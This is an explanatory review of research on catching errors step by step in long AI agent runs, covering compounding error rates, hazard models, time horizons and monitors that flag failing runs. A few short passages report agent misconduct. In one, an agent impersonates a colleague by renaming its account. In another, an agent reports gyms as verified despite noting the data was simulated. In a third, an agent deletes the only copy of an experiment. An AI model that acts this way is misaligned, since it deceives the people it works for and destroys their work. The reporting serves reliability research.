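# Catching errors step by step in long AI agent runs, before they compound

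## What an agent's run consists of, and where a mistake can be caught

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Each round builds on the earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can ruin all the work after it, even when that work looks orderly. Step-level error detection means trying to find such mistakes during the run, early enough for the agent, a program or a person to correct them.

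### A run that failed at step 2

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes one such mistake. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, which is a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, it issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent carried on as though the move had worked, but it was still in the folder where it had started. The command probably gave no error because, when a search of that form finds no repository, the command line treats the whole command as "move to the current folder", which succeeds and prints nothing.

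At step 6 the agent tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and started on the site. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong folder and got no errors. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to Git and got an error because the folder was not a repository.

Each of those commands was a tool call, a request by the model for an outside program to do something. The result is called the observation, even if it is empty. A step consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the observation. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in a run.

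A language model cannot run a command by itself. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, executes its tool calls and determines when the run ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. This definition is practical because the harness affects how well the agent performs. When Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three harnesses on the same command-line tasks, its pass rates were 34%, 39% and 45%. The harness is also a natural place to check for mistakes. If the harness in this run had printed the current folder and its Git status after every command, evidence of the mistake would have been on the screen at step 2.

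The command at step 2 was sensible. The agent's mistake was to take the lack of output as a sign of success, which could just as well be dated to the next turn. Zhao and colleagues place the mistake at step 2 and label it the decisive error, meaning the error that, looking back over the whole run, determined that it would fail. Here it also seems to be the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had. In other runs these can be different steps, because an agent can make a harmless mistake early and a fatal one later.

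Zhao and colleagues place lock-in, the point after which they observed no successful recovery, at step 6. They are explicit that this describes what the agent went on to do and does not prove that rescue was impossible. A person watching the run at step 10 could presumably have moved the files and continued. The pages themselves may have been good. They are cascade errors, wrong only because of the root error at step 2, and a checker that read the text of each page in isolation would have found no fault.

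### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The task came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench runs pass-or-fail tests on the computer's final state and does not score the steps that led to it.

Wang and colleagues write a trajectory as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations, x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on up to a final state xₙ. A task comes with a condition G that the outcome must meet, a set of permitted actions, requirements that must hold throughout and a budget. Completing the task means that G(xₙ) is true, which depends only on the final state. Verifying that the agent took only permitted actions requires checking every action aₜ, because a test of xₙ can detect a forbidden action only if that action happens to leave a trace there.

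When a run fails, the verdict applies equally to every step. The bad assumption at step 2 and the competent page-writing at step 15 get the same "fail", so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

A pass is not much more informative, since 71% of the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had recovered from at least one error. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) assessed the quality of passing runs more directly, using an agent that fixes real software bugs. For each of 47 bugs, it merged several successful runs into a map of routes known to work. It then scored each run by how well the run matched a map built from other runs, and by whether the agent moved sensibly from reading the code to changing it to testing it. Of 1,136 passing runs, 20.2% were rated "Ideal", 69.1% "Solid" and 10.7% "Lucky". The lucky runs reached a working fix despite retrying blindly,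 breaking things that worked before, skipping testing or doing things in a muddled order. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on cut-offs between the tiers that Sahoo and colleagues chose, and they describe the upper cut-off as a reporting convention. A sound solution that takes an unusual route may also score badly against a map of the usual ones. But the spread between models is too wide for the choice of cut-offs to explain. This matters for training, because developers who collect every passing run as an example of good work also collect the lucky ones.

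Developers can likewise train or steer a model with a single score for the final result, called an outcome reward, or with a score for each step given the steps before it, called a process reward. They train process reward models to produce these step scores. In the website run, the outcome reward is a zero at the end, while a good process reward would drop at step 2 or 3, where the agent built on a move it had not confirmed.

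It also matters whether a run is judged in hindsight or online. In hindsight, someone reading the finished run can work backwards from Git's error message at step 23, and the cause is fairly easy to find. Online detection means judging the run while it is under way, from the steps so far. At step 3, an online detector has one command and an empty result to go on. Most commands that print nothing have worked, so the detector has to decide whether this one needs checking. Results from the two settings are not interchangeable, because a method that finds the faulty step in a completed log may be of little use at step 3.

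### How to tell a good detector from a bad one

Suppose a detector scores ten runs in progress from 0 to 1 by how likely each is to have gone off course. The four runs that have gone off course score 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and the six sound runs score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn these scores into alarms.

| Alarm at or above | Alarms raised | Correct alarms | Precision | Recall |
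|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad runs that set off an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but eventually lowers precision because more sound runs set off the alarm.

AUROC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Four bad runs and six good ones make 24 pairs. The bad runs at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than all six good runs, the one at 0.50 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.20 scores higher than three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

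Precision depends on the share of runs that are sound. If there were 60 sound runs instead of six, with scores spread in the same way, the detector would raise ten false alarms at the 0.60 threshold alongside its two correct ones. Precision would fall from 67% to 17%, while recall and AUROC would stay the same. A detector that gives a verdict at every step is likely to face this situation, because sound steps usually far outnumber the step where things went wrong. Most of its alarms can therefore be false even if its AUROC is respectable.

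On 278 pilot runs, Sahoo and colleagues' score separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.755, meaning it ranked a passing run above a failing one in about three out of four pairs. They had tuned the score's weights on those same runs, which inflates the AUROC, and the score is computed from finished runs.

Zhao and colleagues tested the harder, online version. They cut 600 runs off at various points, showed the beginnings to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it whether each run had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time (precision), but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases where lock-in had passed (recall). Half of the 600 runs were failures, so precision in ordinary use would vary with the actual failure rate. Human annotators had set the lock-in points after reading each run to the end, so some of the cases the monitor missed may have been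 impossible to identify from the opening steps. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may fail in ways that are easier or harder to spot.

### How long the tasks have become

The length of a task is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the standard definition of a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time at which METR predicts that the model will succeed on half its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

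METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind the new figures are estimates. The models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none good enough to use.

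Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the numbers. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so improved ability may not explain the whole rise. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time when they monitored training runs and 25% of the time when they wrote the code that serves models to users.

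Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published, that at an 80% success rate real-world horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. People are delegating long tasks anyway. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the first half of 2026 and reports that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time grew nearly tenfold. So agents now routinely attempt tasks that, going by OpenAI's numbers, they fail more often than not.

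The hours a task takes a person are only a rough guide to how many steps an agent will take. The runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated averaged about 35 steps. A run can be long because the task is long or because the agent keeps failing at it, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. They also describe a run in a simulated company where an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message.

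### From the error to the response

Wang and colleagues break a failure like this into origin, spread, detection, response and consequence. In the website run, the error originates when the agent mistakes an empty result for success. It spreads because every later command relies on the agent being in the right folder, and each new page makes that assumption harder to give up.

The agent could have caught the mistake earlier by running one short command to check the current folder. A second model reviewing the run might have flagged the unconfirmed move as a weak step. The agent's own uncertainty, if it had any and something had measured it, might also have served as a warning. Instead, the first warning was Git's error message, 21 steps after the mistake.

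After an alarm, a person or system must still decide whether to intervene. Most successful runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues contained errors that the agents fixed themselves, so intervening at every suspected error would often interrupt a run that was going to succeed, and a badly timed correction can disrupt such a run. The work needed for a repair also depends on when the intervention comes. The website run needed only one correct change of folder at step 3, but by step 23 the agent had to work out which of its 22 earlier steps to distrust.

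Returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo damage outside the agent. In the chat run, it would have cleared the agent's false belief that it had asked Alex Turner, but the account would have kept its new name. The remaining option is to stop and ask a person, which can also go wrong. This agent did ask someone, but then waited until the run ended for an answer from a colleague it had never contacted.

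## How small error rates per step add up to failed tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 70% chance of making no mistakes over 35 steps, about the average length of the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. At 95%, the chance drops to 17%. This calculation is the usual starting point for thinking about long runs, but it can overstate the risk of failure because agents repair many of their mistakes. It can also understate the risk, since the mistakes they don't repair tend to cause more.

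### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^H. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms, which gives

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with a success rate of p = 0.99 per step has a 50% chance of success on a task of about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance. When errors are rare, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the task length that gives a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

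*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this compounding. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times longer. The paper uses the formula only for intuition and states its two assumptions, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the agent never corrects itself.

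By the same formula, the more reliable an agent must be, the fewer steps it can take. At p = 0.99, it can take 22 steps if it must succeed 80% of the time, but only one if it must succeed 99% of the time.

### A half-life in human working time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

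S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the time a person would need to do the task, and T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 51% chance of all succeeding. It also puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter as long. Ord judged that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

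The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### What one error does to the next step

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct check on whether steps are independent. The study covered 2,518 agent runs, most of which had a human-verified label for every step. A step counted as an error only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

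Errors at different steps were not independent. In software engineering, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use (here, tasks in a terminal), the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Because errors cluster in this way, the p^H formula underestimates how many runs finish without a mistake. If the software rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, 23% of 30-step runs would have no mistakes. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found, the figure is 40%. In the other runs, one mistake tends to lead to several.

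The eleven- to fourteenfold jump may partly reflect differences in difficulty between runs, as well as any damage that one error does to later steps. A harder run has more wrong steps both before and after any given point. Suppose, as an invented example, that 96% of runs get 2% of their steps wrong, the other 4% get 70% wrong, and steps within each run are independent. Across all runs combined, the chance of a wrong step is then 2.9% after a correct step and 42% after a wrong one. These rates are close to the software figures, even though no error in the example causes another.

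Real runs are unlikely to divide so sharply, but milder differences could explain part of the jump. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that predict whether a run will fail, because researchers have tested several of them on runs from many tasks at once. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of its findings, almost every pair of runs used to calculate the reported AUROC came from two different tasks, and early prediction was close to guessing among runs of the same task.

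Some of the jump also comes from counting the consequences of a mistake, because each cascade error gets its own "wrong" label. When Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes, the share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Cascade errors result from an earlier mistake, so they don't necessarily mean that the agent has become worse at its work.

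*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controls for differences between tasks by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs of a task tend to share a set of tool calls, which Lee treats as the standard path. After one call off that path, the chance that the next call would also be off it rose by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling the usual rate. A call off the path isn't necessarily a mistake, so this result isn't directly comparable with the step labels. Still, the increase is much smaller than the more than tenfold jump in the raw figures, which suggests that differences between tasks inflate those figures considerably.

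The clearest evidence that errors cause further errors comes from experiments that insert errors deliberately. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so a wrong total carried over from earlier did not count as a new error.

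To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that some histories were entirely correct and others contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning.

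Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling errors planted in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, yet their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes in the history rose. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and another wrong answer is more probable after many wrong answers.

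The self-conditioning effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not remove the effect. Most agents now run on reasoning models, so this form of self-conditioning may matter less than it did.

But an agent's mistakes also change its surroundings. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted histories had no environment behind them. They therefore don't show how much harm comes from the record of an error and how much from the state the error leaves behind. In the website run, the model would still have been in the wrong folder even if its own past text had not affected it.

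Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in real agent tasks by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of the failures in one, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled it. The estimates are rough because an agent can repeat a bad search for other reasons.

### Whether the hazard rises or falls

If errors lead to more errors, the error rate per step should rise during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that it did across nine models and four kinds of synthetic task. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, so part of that drop may come from counting the same mistake repeatedly. The models tested are also old and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

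A curve of the form p^H still fit overall success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Overall success can therefore follow the curve that independent steps would produce even when the steps are not independent.

Mittal also found that success fell faster with task length when less of the history was visible. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they hid all but the latest turns. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Keeping a running total requires only the last answer, but in other work, cutting the history removes useful information along with the old mistakes.

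Longer runs raise error rates for some kinds of work but not others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separately measured how well a model recognises a record it has seen before, processes the current record and keeps a count. Recognition errors rose with length, processing stayed roughly stable, and the count had no errors. The extra recognition errors came from having to remember further back and from mistaking new records for ones it had seen. When the earlier record was a fixed distance back, the model did not get worse. So an error rate can rise because later steps are harder, without any decline in the model.

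Analyses of METR's data seemed to show the hazard falling. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after seeing a new fit to the data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard stays constant over time if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every model, k was below 1, with values clustered around 0.6. For humans, it was about 0.37.

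The choice of curve matters a great deal when work must be reliable. The table shows the horizons each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The falling-hazard model predicts a higher success rate than the constant-hazard model only on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On a four-hour task, it gives the agent a 20% chance of success, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. Ord warns that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and implies a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so nobody knows the horizons that matter most for dependable use.

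A more basic problem with reading a hazard off these curves is that METR's curve compares different tasks, and no task appears in it at two lengths. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every hour of human work on hard tasks and with every eight hours on easy ones, and the test has equal numbers of both at each length. Average success is then 71% on one-hour tasks, 38.5% on four-hour tasks and 34.0% on five-hour tasks. The first hour eliminates 29% of runs, but going from four hours to five eliminates only 12% of those remaining. The hazard is constant for any single task, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

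Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that measuring the curve better cannot rule it out. If tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within a task is at least 0.6. It could be 0.6, 1 or 2, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

Running each task more than once shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to work out the hazard within them. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, two runs will both succeed 50% of the time.

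To pass the same task twice, an agent has to survive the task's total hazard twice. If the hazard is constant, this is as hard as passing a task twice as long once. If the hazard rises as the task progresses, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, and if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long. In Ruiqi Zhao's model, the chance that two runs at length t both succeed equals the single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) · t. The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.4 for a rising hazard with k = 2, and 3.2 for a falling hazard with k = 0.6.

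Applied to METR's public data, this method gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, it pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models. The newer release was less clear. Five strong models allowed the most careful version of the test, which pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. A test restricted to tasks on which METR had actually timed people did not point to a rising hazard for any of ten models.

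The method relies on three assumptions that cannot be verified from the data: repeated runs of a task are independent, tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, and a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. If the last assumption is false, the apparent rise may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) shows that how much performance drops on longer tasks can depend on the type of task. Across 23,392 runs of ten open models, the average partial-credit score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 for those of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

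The evidence that the hazard falls within a task is therefore weak, and the evidence that it rises is stronger but inconclusive. The planted-error experiments show that it can rise, at least in models that don't reason first. To settle the question for current agents, researchers would need to run the same task repeatedly, cut the runs off at several lengths, and plant errors in some of them.

### What repair is worth

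Agents often recover from their errors, which the p^H formula does not account for. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. Easier tasks presumably make both recovery and completion more likely, so recovery may not explain the whole gap. When a later error was of the same type as an earlier one in the run, agents recovered from it 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% when it was of a different type. So a run's history may sometimes help the agent.

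Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much repair matters. A run is in one of three states: sound, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step:

- a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q
- a contaminated run returns to being sound with probability r
- a contaminated run fails for good with probability b
- otherwise the run stays as it is

A contaminated run eventually leaves that state through repair or failure, and the chance that it leaves through failure is b/(r + b). Since errors enter at rate q, the effective failure rate per step is roughly

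q · b / (r + b)

and the half-life is about 0.69 divided by that rate. The table uses q = 0.02 and b = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real agent.

| Repair rate r | Share of errors that become fatal | Effective failure rate per step | Approximate half-life | Exact half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0% | 35 steps | 45 steps |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.0% | 69 steps | 77 steps |
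| 0.5 | 17% | 0.33% | 208 steps | 215 steps |

The exact half-lives are longer because a contaminated run continues for a while before it fails. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 roughly triples the half-life, even though the agent makes new mistakes at the same rate. To get the same gain just by making fewer mistakes, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 2% of steps to about 0.7%. Sampling each step several times and taking a vote lowers q, while noticing and fixing mistakes raises r.

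Real repair rates appear to vary widely with the kind of work. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. If those shares roughly match r/(r + b), then at each contaminated step, repair is about two and a half times as likely as fatal failure in software and about a quarter as likely in computer use.

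Step labels don't directly give the recovery rate r, because a sensible step can still build on a false belief. In software runs, a correct step follows a wrong one about 60% of the time, but in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct in isolation. Rahman and colleagues therefore count a run as recovered only if it solves the task.

The model also treats q, r and b as constants. If errors make further errors more likely, a contaminated run accumulates problems and r probably falls the longer it goes on, so an early repair is worth more than a late one. Every error in the model also has at least one step in which it might be caught, but some real errors have none. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. No later step could have restored it, so a check would have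 had to come before the command ran.

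## Where errors enter, how long they stay hidden, and what causes them

A check during a run helps most if it comes soon after an error enters, before the agent has built much on it. Three studies from 2026 examined runs step by step to find out how much time there is to catch an error. All three found that a run can go wrong long before it ends, but their numbers are hard to compare directly because each study defines the error that matters differently.

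### When errors enter and when they show

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each of the 1,184 failed runs in full and decided the final labels. For each failure, they recorded when the decisive error, lock-in and the first visible sign of a problem, if any, occurred.

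The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

When the researchers measured the gap between the decisive error and lock-in within each run, they found that agents had a median of only one step to repair the error. Subtracting the two medians instead gives five steps. In 39% of failures, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, while in 239 runs, a fifth of the total, it came more than ten steps later.

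Lock-in describes only the agent's own behaviour, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that a checker would have been too late. None of these runs recovered from its decisive error, so the annotators had to judge when the agent stopped working against the error and began to build on it.

Agents tend to make their first mistake earlier in terminal tasks than in software engineering. Rahman and colleagues looked for the first mistake in 1,851 terminal runs, 565 software engineering runs and 102 bioinformatics runs. In the failed runs they released as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in terminal work and step 14 in software engineering, although both kinds of run had a median length of about 24 steps. Their definition of a mistake probably explains part of this difference, because they count only decisions that the agent commits to, and an agent fixing a bug often spends its first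 steps reading code.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also found that errors came later. In the 486 failed runs they labelled, from customer-service and long coding tasks, the error that caused the failure often occurred in the middle of the run or later. In both kinds of task, the agents gathered information before making the decisions that mattered.

Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. The median origin of the failure was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. This gap can't be compared with the delay that Zhao and colleagues measured, because Wang and colleagues date the symptom to the final wrong output or the end of the run. A warning halfway through would not count. They also have no figure for how well human annotators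 would agree on the labels.

Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from a collection that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) released with *CodeTracer*, and Rahman and colleagues drew on the same collection. Because these two larger studies share a source, their agreement about terminal tasks is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

### What causes the errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

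| Group | Cause | Share of decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
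| | Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| Environment and other (9.4%) | An outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misuse of information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with a share between 44% and 80%.

In one false-premise run, an agent running Google's Gemini had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. Its first command used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and failed because sudo could not be found. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission. Its next command tried to create the directory without sudo and, only if that worked, to add a user group with sudo. The only error was again the missing sudo, so creating the directory must have worked.

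The agent nevertheless concluded that it could not write there. It built the directory inside its home folder instead and checked the permissions on that copy, which were fine. That folder was /root, which belongs to the administrator, so the agent almost certainly had full rights from the start and never needed sudo.

The other studies also mostly found errors that the agents had the information to avoid. Wang and colleagues classed 42% of origins as wrong decisions made with adequate information and 11% as observations that an agent misread or dropped. Another 26% were fabrications, such as passing a tool a made-up placeholder instead of a real access key. In the runs Qi and colleagues labelled, about 98% of the critical errors conflicted with the task instructions or with something earlier in the run. However, their annotators were looking for mistakes they could tie to such evidence,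 which made this result more likely.

Hindsight probably inflates all these figures. Annotators know how the run ended, so they know which line of output mattered, but the agent saw that line among hundreds of others.

The cause of an error still affects which check to use. A reviewer who reads the same record as the agent can notice a forgotten requirement. Catching a false premise may require running a new command, because the record may not contain the fact that would refute it, as in the website run. If the agent lacks knowledge, the reviewer has to know more than the agent.

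### Root errors and their consequences

A list of mistakes can mislead readers about causes because one mistake can produce others. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes by type and label each as a root error or a cascade error. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of root errors for five of the ten types, calculated by multiplying their figures.

| Type of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share that are root errors | Approximate root errors |
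|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid or repeated command | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment, such as a wrong folder | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Memory, such as a forgotten sub-goal | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

Most action mistakes are symptoms of earlier errors, as Rahman and colleagues conclude, but action mistakes are so common that they are still the largest single source of root errors. Among first mistakes, however, reasoning and planning account for 46% and action for 24%. A checker that looks for failed commands will therefore find many mistakes, but often some steps after the one that caused them.

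The types of mistakes also change during a run. Tool and environment mistakes fall from 14% of all mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last. Mistakes in checking the work or deciding that it is finished appear mainly at the end.

The sorting is approximate. A second language model's agreement with the first, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 on root versus cascade but only 0.30 on the 88 detailed categories behind the broad types.

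### How failures stay hidden

In 69.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent never solved the task after its first mistake, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. When there was no visible problem to prompt it, the agent noticed its mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery and self-detection results "directional" because they come from smaller samples.

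The combined percentages also depend on the mix of tasks. Agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but usually solved the task anyway, because failing tests exposed the problem. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their mistakes but still failed.

Of the failed runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct (70.7% of the software failures and 87.6% of the terminal ones). This share is high partly because the annotators found no single turning point in about 43% of all failures, so every step in those runs, including the last, counts as correct. Without those runs, the share falls to about 72%.

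Rahman and colleagues describe these failures, which make up half of the software failures, as building up through several weak decisions. The figures on first mistakes don't cover them.

A run that ends without a visible error may still have shown one earlier. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, so the presence of a signal barely distinguishes the two. But the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the failed runs, because it counts only responses before lock-in, when recovery stops being possible, and lock-in often comes before the first signal. Successful runs have no lock-in, so the agent has until the end to respond.

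Wang and colleagues found evidence that contradicted the error before the final symptom appeared in 68 of the 95 failed runs, or 72%. In 41 of those runs, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

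In 32 of the 68 runs, contrary evidence was already available when the error entered, so a check at that moment could in principle have used it. But Wang and colleagues did not annotate successful runs in the same way. Those runs may also contain plenty of unused contrary evidence, and if so, its presence would be a poor sign of an error.

Li and colleagues found that ineffective steps made up 22% of the total in solved runs and 40% in unsolved ones, while correct changes made up 30% and 21%. They argue that agents in failed runs still find useful information but don't turn it into correct action. Their figures support this only weakly, because the remaining steps are useful exploration, and their share must also have been about nine points lower in unsolved runs (39%, compared with 48%).

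### Why the labels disagree about the step

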